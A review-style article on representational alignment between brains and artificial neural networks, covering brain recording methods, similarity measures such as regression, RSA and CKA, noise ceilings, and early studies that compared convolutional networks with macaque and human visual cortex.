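# Representational similarity between brains and artificial neural networks

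## What is being compared, and how

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a sentence, by adjusting many internal settings. As the network processes an input, it produces internal activity in the form of numbers, which neuroscientists can compare with recordings from the brain of a person or an animal that receives the same input. Since 2014, many neuroscientists have reported a resemblance between the two, in that a network's activity can be used to predict, with some accuracy, the activity of brain areas that deal with the same kind of input. Research on this resemblance is called representational alignment. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey, treats it as a question shared by cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, and argues that these fields often duplicate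 each other's work because they have too little contact.

In this literature, a *representation* is the pattern of activity that a stimulus produces across a set of neurons or network units.

### From a picture to a list of numbers

The elements of a network are its units. Their ancestor dates from 1943, when, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that either turns on or does not. A modern unit puts out a graded number, its *activation*. Units sit in layers. Each unit takes the activations of the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, write this for a whole layer at once:

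r⁽ˡ⁾ = f(W⁽ˡ⁾ r⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

Here r⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of activations in layer l, W⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of weights leading into that layer, b⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of biases, and f is the nonlinear function, which often just replaces negative numbers with zero.

AlexNet is an eight-layer convolutional network that in 2012 far outdid earlier programs at sorting photographs into a thousand categories. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes how such networks process an image. A photograph of a dog, for example, enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The first layer applies a set of small filters at every position in the image, and each filter produces a map of where a particular pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain tilt. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the map, so the exact position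 of the edge matters less. Later layers process the maps they receive in much the same way, and their units respond to larger regions of the image and to more complex features, such as parts of objects and eventually whole faces. The last layer has one unit per category, and if the network classifies the photograph correctly, the unit for the dog's breed has the highest activation.

Researchers comparing a network with the brain usually have little interest in its final answer. Instead, they record the activations of an intermediate layer, one number per unit, and this list is the network's representation of the dog at that layer. For a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and processes them as separate "tokens", the list can contain up to 197 × 768 values, or about 151,000, for one picture. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) kept 2,000 of them for their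 analysis in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. Language models similarly produce a list of activations for each word or piece of a word at every layer.

### What training improves

A new network has random weights. Researchers often keep a copy in this state, called an *untrained network*, as a control. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that improves a quantity called the *objective*. A network's designers choose the objective, so it is one of the few things about the network that they know for certain and can vary.

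AlexNet was trained to label images correctly. People had sorted over a million photographs into categories, and training reduced the difference between the network's output and the human label. In *self-supervised learning*, the target comes from the data, so nobody has to label anything. *BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026), a Stanford lecture on software for scoring models against brain data, describes several variants. A masked autoencoder is given an image with 75% of its patches hidden and has to reconstruct the missing pixels. I-JEPA also hides parts of the image, but the network has to predict a representation of the hidden region rather than its pixels.

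In *contrastive learning*, the network receives two altered copies of one picture, perhaps cropped or recoloured, and training makes their representations more similar and those of different pictures less similar. CLIP, a model that appears in many brain studies, applies this method to pictures and their captions. Language models such as GPT-2 learn by *next-word prediction*. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text, and training raises the probability of the word that comes next. This is also self-supervised, because the correct word is already in the text.

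### The same picture in a brain

When a monkey or a person looks at the dog, signals travel from the retina to the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head. In the mid-20th century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in cat V1 that respond best to a light or dark bar at a particular position and angle, and others that prefer a particular angle but tolerate small shifts in position. The *ventral stream*, which supports object recognition, runs from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Cells further along the stream respond to larger parts of the scene and to more complex features.

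AlexNet resembles the visual system by design. Its filters imitate Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, which respond to a feature at a particular position, and its pooling imitates their complex cells, which tolerate shifts in position. Lindsay rightly concludes that only similarities engineers did not build in can count as evidence that a network is a model of vision.

The *auditory cortex* lies along the top of the temporal lobe, at the side of the head. Its primary area is organized roughly by sound frequency, and the areas around it respond to more complex properties, including those that distinguish speech and music. The *language network* is a set of frontal and temporal areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond more to written or spoken language than to other demanding tasks. Oota, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* that rodents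 and monkeys are of little or no use for studying language. Language studies therefore can't rely on the most detailed recordings, which come from animals.

### Recording methods

A *microelectrode* is a fine wire placed in brain tissue, close enough to a neuron to pick up its spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal to each other. Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari describe one macaque data set with responses to 22,248 pictures, recorded from 1,024 channels in each of two monkeys, spread over V1, V4 and IT. Each channel in that data set pools the spikes of neurons near the electrode. The method misses everything outside the electrodes' reach. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that the sample may also be biased, since electrodes can favour certain classes of neuron.

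*Electrocorticography* (ECoG) records from strips or grids of electrodes on the surface of the cortex. Surgeons implant them in patients with drug-resistant epilepsy to find where the seizures begin. Each electrode picks up the summed activity of a large population of neurons, spanning several cubic millimetres according to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*. The signal above 70 Hz may track the spiking of the neurons underneath (*The Potential of Stereotactic-EEG for Brain-Computer Interfaces*). Surgeons place the electrodes according to clinical need, so coverage is patchy. The grids also pick up little from cortex inside the folds. The tissue under them may not be healthy (*Electrocorticography of Spatial Shifting and Attentional Selection in Human Superior Parietal Cortex*).

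*Functional magnetic resonance imaging* (fMRI) needs no surgery and covers the whole brain. It measures the ratio of oxygenated to deoxygenated blood, which depends on the activity of neurons. *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience* stresses that this measure is indirect. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, and each voxel's value is an average over all the neurons inside it, so differences between neighbouring neurons are lost. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, which is often used to test vision models, a voxel is 1.8 mm on each side, or just under six cubic millimetres. fMRI also loses most of the timing of neural activity. In a widely used set of recordings, eight people listened to 27 spoken stories (78,893 words in about 370 minutes) while the scanner took one image every two seconds. Each image therefore spans about seven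 words, and the blood response lags several seconds behind them.

*Electroencephalography* (EEG) and *magnetoencephalography* (MEG) measure brain activity from outside the skull with millisecond resolution. EEG electrodes on the scalp measure voltage. *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods* explains that these potentials weaken rapidly as they pass through the skull, because bone conducts poorly. The spread of current through tissue also blurs them, which limits the spatial resolution of both methods, according to *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping*. MEG sensors measure the magnetic fields produced by the same currents. The skull distorts these fields less, but MEG reaches only the shallow parts of the brain and requires a shielded room.

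| Method | Resolution in space | Resolution in time | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectrode | 0.05–0.35 mm around the tip | individual spikes | *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods* |
| ECoG | about 1 cm | about 5 ms | *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods* |
| fMRI | a few millimetres | 1–4 s per whole-brain scan | *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience*; Oota and colleagues |
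| MEG | millimetres | milliseconds | *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping* |
| EEG | centimetres | milliseconds | *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping* |

Whatever the recording method, the brain's response to the dog is also a list of numbers, with one number per neuron, electrode, sensor or voxel. *How can a neural network be like the brain?*, a tutorial, describes how to compare the two systems. The researcher shows the same stimuli to the network and the brain and puts each system's responses in a table with one row per stimulus. The two tables have different columns, with no given correspondence between them. An *encoding model* handles this by learning, from some of the stimuli, to predict the brain responses as weighted sums of network activations, and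 the researcher then tests it on the remaining stimuli. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) doesn't need to match columns, because it compares which stimuli produce similar responses within each system.

### Three things that "similar" can mean

The weakest claim is that the two systems carry the same information. If a layer's activations predict how a patch of inferior temporal (IT) cortex will respond to new pictures, then the layer contains at least part of what the patch encodes about those pictures. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, distinguish information that is merely present from explicit information, which a weighted sum can extract. The pixels of a photograph contain everything it shows about the dog in it, but no weighted sum of pixels will reliably tell dogs from cats. Linear encoding models test for explicit information.

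They also test in one direction only. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) notes that most evaluations predict the brain from the model, and its experiments start from an asymmetry between this and predicting the model from the brain. A network that predicts a brain area well may still hold a great deal of information that the area does not. Agreement on one task is even weaker evidence of similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues formally that two representations equivalent for reconstructing the entire input are equivalent for every task that can be derived from it, whereas two that agree only on a task such as identifying the object's category may have discarded different details.

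A stronger claim is that the systems arrange stimuli in the same geometry. Kriegeskorte and Kievit treat each stimulus as a point in a space that has one dimension per neuron. Dog and wolf may lie close together and truck far from both. The full set of distances shows which distinctions the system represents strongly and which it represents weakly or not at all. Many different arrangements would allow someone to tell dogs from trucks, so the presence of that information does not determine the geometry. The geometry matters because other brain areas can easily group items that lie close together.

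The strongest claim is that both systems perform the same computation, meaning they get from input to output by the same steps. In the vision scientist David Marr's scheme, this is the algorithmic level, between the problem a system solves and the physical parts that solve it. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing representations captures similarity at this level, but comparing behaviour alone does not, because very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. Other researchers doubt that comparing representations is much more reliable.

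Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one easy (linear) and one hard (highly nonlinear). It made no errors on new examples of either property, but in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard one for about 5%. Under RSA, the network looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy task and very different from one that had learned only the hard task. A high RSA score can therefore reflect similarity in only the easy part of what two systems do.

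Bertram and colleagues deliberately changed how networks were organised internally. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, and in half of them an extra term in the objective pushed each unit to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The specialised networks' RSA similarity to the ordinary networks was 0.961, about the same as the 0.958 among the ordinary networks, but a measure of how the units group by their responses fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks also did worse on heavily blurred digits, with 28% correct against 32%. This is a workshop paper, and digit recognisers are very different from cortex, but the result is enough to show that a matching geometry does not guarantee a matching mechanism.

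Most studies comparing brains and networks measure information or geometry and infer the computation from it. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) observes that earlier work has mostly compared how the two systems represent the same stimuli, and proposes testing instead whether they preserve the same transformations between stimuli. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* argues that even if an outside observer can decode, say, an object's category from a brain recording, the brain itself may not use that code. Lampinen and colleagues accept a pattern as a representation only if one can reliably decode its content and if changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. Few comparisons with networks meet the second condition. Inferring a shared computation may still be reasonable in a given case, but it requires more evidence than a similarity score.

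### What each kind of evidence can establish

If a network's activity predicts recorded brain responses, the two share information for the stimuli tested, at the resolution of the recording. Comparing many models also shows which properties, such as size, objective or training data, are associated with higher scores, although models that differ in one of these usually differ in others too. Some networks trained on a task without any brain data develop activity patterns that neuroscientists have also found in the brain. The task and architecture were enough to produce these patterns in the network, but the brain may have developed them differently.

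Control tests replace the network with something simpler, such as an untrained network or a count of words. If the substitute scores nearly as well, little of the network's score comes from what it learned. Experiments that intervene come closest to testing computation, because the model must correctly predict what happens in situations that nobody has yet recorded. Lindsay reports that researchers have used networks to design images meant to make a neuron fire as much as possible, and that these images pushed real neurons beyond their normal firing rates. Models fitted to brain recordings, including decoders that reconstruct what a person saw or heard, show that the recordings contain the relevant information. Because these models were trained on brain data, they cannot show that networks come to resemble brains without it.

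## How similarity is measured

Comparing the same network with the same brain recordings can produce quite different scores, depending on the measure. Every measure counts some differences between the two systems and ignores others.

### Linear predictivity

The most common measure is *linear predictivity*, which is how well an encoding model predicts brain responses to new stimuli. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) used a fairly typical procedure to compute it for 47 vision models and the fMRI responses of ten people to three-second video clips.

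They ran every clip through each model and kept the activations from up to 15 of its layers, averaged over the three seconds. They then compressed each layer's activations to 5,919 numbers by taking sums of them with random weights, which roughly preserves the distances between stimuli.

The next step is the fit. Call the table of features X and the table of a brain area's responses Y. Ridge regression finds the table of weights B that minimises

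‖Y − XB‖² + λ‖B‖²

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The first term measures the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. With 5,919 features and only 1,000 training clips, many sets of weights would fit the training responses perfectly, including their noise, and the penalty makes the fit favour small weights. Höfling and colleagues tried 19 values of λ, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁹, and kept the one that best predicted responses to training clips left out of the fit.

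They did this for every layer. For each model and brain area, they then chose the layer with the highest average score on the training clips. Choosing it on the test clips would inflate the score by chance, especially for models with many layers.

Finally, they predicted the responses to 102 clips they had not used in the fitting. The participants had seen each of these clips ten times rather than three, so the averaged responses contained less noise. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variance in the responses that the predictions explain. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) instead reports the median correlation between predicted and actual responses. The two measures are not interchangeable, because if every prediction is twice as large as it should be, R² falls but the correlation stays the same.

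### Representational similarity analysis

RSA starts from the same two tables but fits no weights. For each pair of stimuli, the researcher computes how different the two patterns of activity are. Höfling and colleagues used one minus the correlation between the patterns, and Euclidean distance is another common choice. The results form a *representational dissimilarity matrix*, a table with a row and a column for every stimulus. For 102 clips, it covers 5,151 distinct pairs.

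The researcher builds one matrix from the network and one from the brain area, and then correlates the two lists of 5,151 numbers.

### Three other measures

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) also compares relations between stimuli. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks with each other. After subtracting each unit's average activation, the usual linear version is

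CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one system and every unit in the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Comparing the two systems' tables of similarities between stimuli gives the same number, so CKA is closely related to RSA. One difference, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), is that CKA measures the similarity of two patterns by their dot product, whereas RSA usually uses a correlation or cosine. A dot product grows with the strength of the patterns, so stimuli that produce unusually strong patterns have more influence on the CKA score.

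*Procrustes distance* compares two systems' responses as clouds of points, with one point per stimulus. The researcher centres both clouds, scales them to the same size, and rotates or reflects one until it lies as close as possible to the other. The distance is the remaining gap, given by the minimum of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q, where X and Y are the centred and scaled response matrices.

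*One-to-one matching* pairs each unit with a single neuron and averages the pairs' correlations. It requires equal numbers of units and neurons, but real datasets rarely have them. Soft matching removes this requirement by letting a unit divide its weight among several neurons. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) tested soft matching, among other methods, in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*.

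### What each measure ignores

Suppose system A has two units, and system B is identical except that its second unit responds ten times as strongly. Three stimuli produce the patterns (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) in A, and so (0,0), (1,0) and (0,10) in B. Regression maps A to B perfectly by keeping the first unit and multiplying the second by ten. But the Euclidean distances between the three patterns are 1, 1 and 1.41 in A and 1, 10 and 10.05 in B, and these two lists correlate at only about 0.50.

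The other measures also differ. Linear CKA is about 0.80. The best rotation and rescaling of A leaves about 30% of the variance in B unexplained, so the Procrustes distance is well above zero. One-to-one matching gives a perfect score because each unit correlates perfectly with its counterpart.

If system A's patterns are rotated by 45 degrees instead of stretched, all the distances between them stay the same. RSA with Euclidean distances, CKA and Procrustes distance therefore all indicate perfect similarity, as does regression. But the best one-to-one pairing has an average correlation of only about 0.68, so the measures cannot be ranked simply from lenient to strict.

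Ordinary features of the data can have the same effect as stretching an axis. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplicated units, redundant features and biased measurement among the things that can lower RSA and CKA scores between systems that match in other respects. If a recording contained a hundred copies of A's second unit, the Euclidean distances would change exactly as they do when the axis is stretched tenfold.

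Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, describe six groups of transformations that researchers commonly regard as irrelevant, ranging from a new order of the units to any invertible linear transformation plus a constant. An invertible linear transformation mixes the units by weighted sums in a way that another set of weighted sums can undo. The changes that each measure ignores are:

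| Measure | New order of units | Rotation | Same scaling of all units | Separate scaling of each unit | Any invertible linear transformation | Same pattern added to every response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, no penalty | yes | yes | yes | in the predicting system | in the predicting system | yes |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| RSA, correlation distance | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
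| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Procrustes distance, centred and scaled | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| One-to-one matching by correlation | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should not ignore every invertible linear transformation, even though the next layer of a network could undo such a transformation and leave the output unchanged. They prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, a measure that ignores all these transformations gives the same score for almost any representation. This condition usually holds for vision models, whose layers have far more units than an experiment has pictures. They also observe that networks trained from different random weights tend to have large activity along the same directions, so a measure should take scale into account.

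The second objection still applies to linear predictivity as neuroscientists use it, but the first has less force. Neuroscientists test the mapping on new stimuli, which shows whether it has merely memorised the old ones. The ridge penalty also makes directions with small variance harder to use, so scale has some influence.

### Noise ceilings

A neuron rarely responds to the same picture in exactly the same way twice. Even a perfect model couldn't predict this variation. The best score such a model could get is called the *noise ceiling*.

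To estimate the ceiling, researchers present each stimulus many times, split the repeats into two halves, average each half and correlate the averages. Suppose the correlation is 0.5. The average of all the repeats is more reliable than either half, and the standard Spearman–Brown correction gives its reliability as 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. About two thirds of the variance in the averaged responses comes from the stimuli, and the rest is noise. A perfect model would correlate with these averages at √0.67, or 0.82.

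A real model with a raw correlation of 0.41 therefore reaches half the ceiling. It explains 0.41², or 17%, of the total variance, which is 25% of the most that any model could explain (67%).

A paper could thus report the same result as 0.41, 0.50, 0.17 or 0.25, and all four would be correct. Some papers report raw scores, some divide by a ceiling estimated within one person or animal, and others divide by a ceiling based on the agreement between individuals. Feather and colleagues object that common benchmarks use different ceilings, which makes it unclear what a perfect score would be. They recommend correcting for the consistency of both the recordings and the fitted mapping, because a mapping fitted to limited data is also noisy. Percentages from two papers are comparable only if both papers normalised in the same way.

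### Using other brains as the standard

The ceiling in the worked example is for a perfect model of one individual. But no two brains are identical, and it may be unreasonable to expect a model to resemble an animal more closely than another animal of the same species does. The NeuroAI Turing Test, which Feather and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the similarity between brains as its standard. The researcher picks a measure and computes the distance between every pair of animals, then between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's are not systematically larger. Feather and colleagues also want models of a whole organism to match behaviour in the same way.

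By this standard, some models are closer to the goal than their raw scores suggest. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the agreement between animals on common recordings from macaque IT, and nearly 90% in mouse visual cortex. Models of macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex fall far short of the agreement between animals, and models of hearing and language also have gaps to close.

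However, a model may pass only because the recordings are noisy or come from too few animals for the statistical test to detect a difference. Feather and colleagues accept this, and they answer that a pass should prompt researchers to collect harder data sets. This is sensible advice, but a pass still depends as much on the data as on the model.

The outcome also depends on how researchers measure agreement between brains. Höfling and colleagues computed a lower estimate by predicting one person's responses from another's, and an upper estimate by predicting them from the average of the other nine people, which cancels out much of the individual noise. The best models matched or exceeded brain-to-brain agreement in almost every visual area with regression, but not with RSA. Höfling and colleagues also proposed a stricter test, based on how each brain area relates to all the others.

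### Choosing the mapping from experiments on animals

Thobani and colleagues suggest choosing the class of mappings by experiment. Their *inter-animal transform class* is the strictest class that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. One class is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other. For example, one-to-one matchings are a proper subset of linear mappings. Exact one-to-one matching is unlikely to be right for brains, since one person's neocortex can have up to twice as many neurons as another's.

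The first test of the idea used a simulated population of copies of one network, which differed only in their initial random weights and the order of their training data, but ridge regression predicted the middle layers of one copy from another only moderately well. The units' nonlinear function caused the difficulty. The activations of two copies were almost linearly related before the function was applied, and less so afterwards. A mapping that undoes the function, applies a linear transformation and then reapplies the function was much more accurate. It predicted about as well as a seven-layer network trained for the purpose on a million examples, and was better at distinguishing different layers.

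The results from real brains were less clear. In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of this mapping predicted one animal from others better than ridge regression did. In human fMRI data, ridge regression did best, perhaps because a voxel averages over too many neurons for the nonlinear function to show. Soft matching was the least accurate in all three populations. It was also worse than ridge regression at telling brain areas apart, because it failed to match the same area in two individuals.

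Activity in one brain should predict activity in another, and vice versa, so Thobani and colleagues also map in both directions between a model and a brain. In human visual cortex, predicting model activity from brain activity distinguished the models much more clearly than the usual approach of predicting brain activity from model activity. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that copies of a network with different random weights may not vary in the way that animals do.

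### Can the measures identify a known model?

Nobody knows the correct model of the brain, so experiments on brains cannot show whether the highest-scoring model is the right one. Han and colleagues therefore replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew. They recorded 3,000 units from each layer of this target network and scored six candidate networks against them. One candidate had the same architecture as the target, usually trained from different random weights. The test was easy because there was no measurement noise and the correct architecture was among the candidates.

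Regression identified the right architecture for most layers, but for some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the best match was CORnet-S, which does. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might wrongly conclude that its circuit was recurrent. CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target, though some wrong ones scored nearly as high.

The candidates were also easier to tell apart with photographs and rendered objects than with the texture and noise images that one widely used benchmark employs for V1 and V2. Han and colleagues then removed the exact architecture from the candidates and tested only whether the measures could identify the target as a convolutional network or a transformer. For many layers, neither measure could do so reliably. In their comparison with real recordings, AlexNet predicted macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted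 another AlexNet. A better model may therefore get only a slightly higher regression score on such data.

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) added realistic noise and used human judgements instead of brain recordings. In its data set, people saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation of the features of each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million of these judgements. They then used one model at a time to generate artificial judgements, as variable as those of real people, and fitted all 20 models to the artificial data from scratch.

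If the method worked, the model that generated the data would predict them best. This happened less than half the time with 100,000 artificial trials, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the scores are informative, but the mistakes were systematic. For example, one version of CLIP often best predicted data that other models had generated. Reducing every model to 500 features didn't help, so the number of fitted weights didn't explain the mistakes. Researchers most often failed to identify the models whose geometry the fitting had changed the most.

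Less flexible fits made the models easier to tell apart, but they predicted the human judgements less well. Thobani and colleagues argue that this trade-off is avoidable because their best mappings both predicted responses well and separated brain areas well. But telling V1 from V4 is probably easier than choosing between two rival models of V4, so the two findings are compatible. Avitan and Golan caution that their result doesn't show how severe the problem is for brain recordings, which consist of many continuous signals rather than single choices.

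### Why different models get the same regression score

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, give a mathematical account of how very different networks can predict a brain area equally well. They split a model's activity into independent directions, ordered by how much the activity varies along each one. The error on new stimuli, as a share of the total, is then

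E(p) = Σᵢ Wᵢ Eᵢ(p)

Here p is the number of training stimuli, and Wᵢ is the share of the brain's response variance that lies along the model's direction i. Eᵢ(p) determines how much of that share the regression still fails to predict, and depends only on how the model's variance is spread over its directions. Regression learns directions with large variance from few stimuli but needs many more to learn those with small variance.

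A model can predict well because its strongest directions align with the brain's, or because its variance is spread in a way that suits the regression. Two models can also have the same error for different reasons. An error of 0.3 might come from three directions that contribute 0.1 each, or from a hundred that contribute 0.003 each.

Canatar and colleagues checked the formula on 516 layers from 32 vision networks. It predicted the measured errors almost perfectly for V4 and IT, and slightly less well for V1 and V2, for which they had only 135 images. They also calculated how well a layer would do if it had the directions of one stage of a network and the variances of another. Late layers did better for IT mainly because their directions matched the brain's responses, while early layers did better for V1 mainly because of how their variance was spread. An early layer's higher score for V1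 therefore does not necessarily mean that its features are closer to the brain's.

### Same function, different representation

Even a measure that captured representations perfectly might reveal little about what a network does. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that networks can produce the same outputs with different hidden representations. They studied simple networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function. Such a network turns an input x into a hidden representation W₁x and then into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible transformation Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation but leaves every output the same. The stretched system B from the earlier example is one such case. If B's next layer divides the second unit's activation by ten, A and B produce identical outputs, although their distance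 matrices correlate at only 0.50.

Braun and colleagues described every set of weights that solves a given task optimally, and many of these allow the hidden patterns to take almost any geometry. In one demonstration, a network that had learned a hierarchy of items still produced correct outputs when its hidden patterns, once plotted, formed the outline of an elephant.

In their simulations, how well regression predicted one network from another depended less on whether the two computed the same function than on which type of solution each had. Some solutions also retain input information that is irrelevant to the task, and a network that has discarded this information cannot predict one that has kept it. RSA scores involving these looser solutions varied unpredictably as the weights changed, even though the function stayed the same.

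An important exception occurs when the weights themselves are noisy. The solutions that best withstand this noise all have the same geometry, which depends on the task's training data. Neither noise in the input nor a need to perform well on new data has this effect. Synapses are noisy, so brains may be under pressure to adopt such solutions, and the training of artificial networks may favour similar ones for other reasons. Similar geometry would then reflect a shared need for robustness as well as a shared task.

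The proof covers only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found a similar result in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. They found weights that turned its hidden activity into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any training image. They had to search for these weights deliberately, and the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them.

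## Predicting responses in visual cortex

By the early 2010s, neuroscientists could predict fairly well how individual V1 neurons respond to new images. They had much less success with V4 and IT, where nobody had identified the features that drive the neurons. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, looked for these features indirectly. They searched for networks that were good at recognising objects and then checked whether the networks' activations predicted the recorded responses.

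### Networks chosen for recognising objects

The stimuli were 5,760 images of 64 computer-rendered objects from eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. The objects varied in position, size and angle, and each appeared in front of a randomly chosen natural scene, so the background was unrelated to the category. Two macaques saw each image for 100 milliseconds while electrode arrays recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. A site's response was its average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

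Yamins and colleagues then generated thousands of small convolutional networks. Each network had 57 design settings, including the number of layers (one to three) and the size of the region each unit responds to. The weights were random, within limits that were also settings. The researchers scored each network on how accurately a simple classifier could name an object's category from the network's output. They also scored its linear predictivity for IT, measured as the median share of explainable variance it accounted for across the recording sites.

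They picked 2,016 of the networks at random, found another 2,043 by an automated search for higher accuracy, and 1,876 by a search for better prediction of IT. In all three groups, the more accurate networks tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 in the random group and 0.78 in the group selected for accuracy. The best networks selected for accuracy predicted IT as well as those selected for predicting IT. No single design setting correlated with IT prediction nearly as strongly as accuracy did, which makes a simpler explanation, such as the size of the units' receptive regions, unlikely.

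Yamins and colleagues then built a much more accurate network, which combined several deeper ones and had four layers and 1,250 outputs. They tuned its design on images with different objects, categories and backgrounds from the test images. It recognised objects in the test images about as well as people did. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below predicted 51.7% in V4, compared with 34.1% for the best other model, which imitated area V2.

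Yamins and colleagues tested whether their network predicted IT only because both distinguish object categories. They compared it with a hypothetical model given only each image's category label. This model predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than the network did, and it explained almost none of the variance in V4. The network therefore also captured differences between images of the same category.

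### Why the result was surprising

In earlier models of this kind, researchers adjusted filters or nonlinear functions separately for each neuron. For the 2014 network, they used brain recordings only in the last step, the regression, and not to shape the features. The match with V4 was perhaps the more striking of the two, because an intermediate layer came to resemble an intermediate brain area even though the training goal concerned only the network's final output.

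Yamins and colleagues concluded that evolution and development had selected the ventral stream for recognising objects, and that a hierarchical network optimised for the same task arrives at similar features. The argument depends on both the hierarchy and the task, since a model containing only the object labels predicted neural responses poorly. Neuroscience also deserves some of the credit, because the convolutional design already imitated the visual system. The 2014 networks were weak by later standards, and studies with the Brain-Score benchmark have since examined whether more accurate networks continue to predict brain responses better.

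### The geometry of IT

A regression can use a feature even if that feature accounts for very little of the network's activity. In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) avoided this by using RSA. They compared 37 model representations with human fMRI data for 96 colour images of isolated objects, and with recordings from monkey IT for 92 of the same images.

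In both species, IT separates animate from inanimate things and groups human faces with animal faces, even though the two kinds of face look quite different. Twenty-seven of the models were older computer-vision features and models of the ventral stream, most of them untrained or trained without labels. Several grouped the human faces, which looked alike, but none reproduced the rest of this structure. All 27 combined had a rank correlation of 0.17 with human IT, compared with a noise ceiling between 0.26 and 0.48.

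AlexNet did better, with a correlation with human IT that rose from 0.03 in the first layer to 0.24 in the seventh, just short of the ceiling. The correlation dropped to 0.13 in the eighth layer, which holds the scores for the thousand categories. This agrees with the result for the model based only on the labels, since IT again resembled the features used for classification more than the classification itself.

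Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then trained three simple classifiers on AlexNet's seventh layer to separate animate from inanimate things, faces from other images, and bodies from other images. A weighted combination of these classifiers and the network's layers reached 0.38 on images left out of the fit, which is within the range of the ceiling. The same procedure with the 27 older models reached only 0.13. AlexNet thus contained the distinctions found in IT, though less prominently, whereas the older models largely lacked them.

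Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte inferred that a model of IT may need intensive training with category labels. But AlexNet also had more layers than most of its competitors and was trained on 1.2 million images, while the two older models that used labels were trained on 884. The comparison therefore could not separate the effect of labels from those of depth and the number of training images.

### Which layer matches which area

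If a network and the ventral stream both build complex features out of simple ones, early layers should match early areas and later layers should match later areas. Güçlü and van Gerven tested this with human fMRI in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, a 2014 preprint that was followed by a journal version in 2015. The preprint used data from one person, who viewed 1,750 greyscale photographs for model fitting and 120 for testing. For each of 25,915 voxels, Güçlü and van Gerven fitted one encoding model per layer of an eight-layer network and assigned the voxel to the layer whose model had the smallest error on held-out images.

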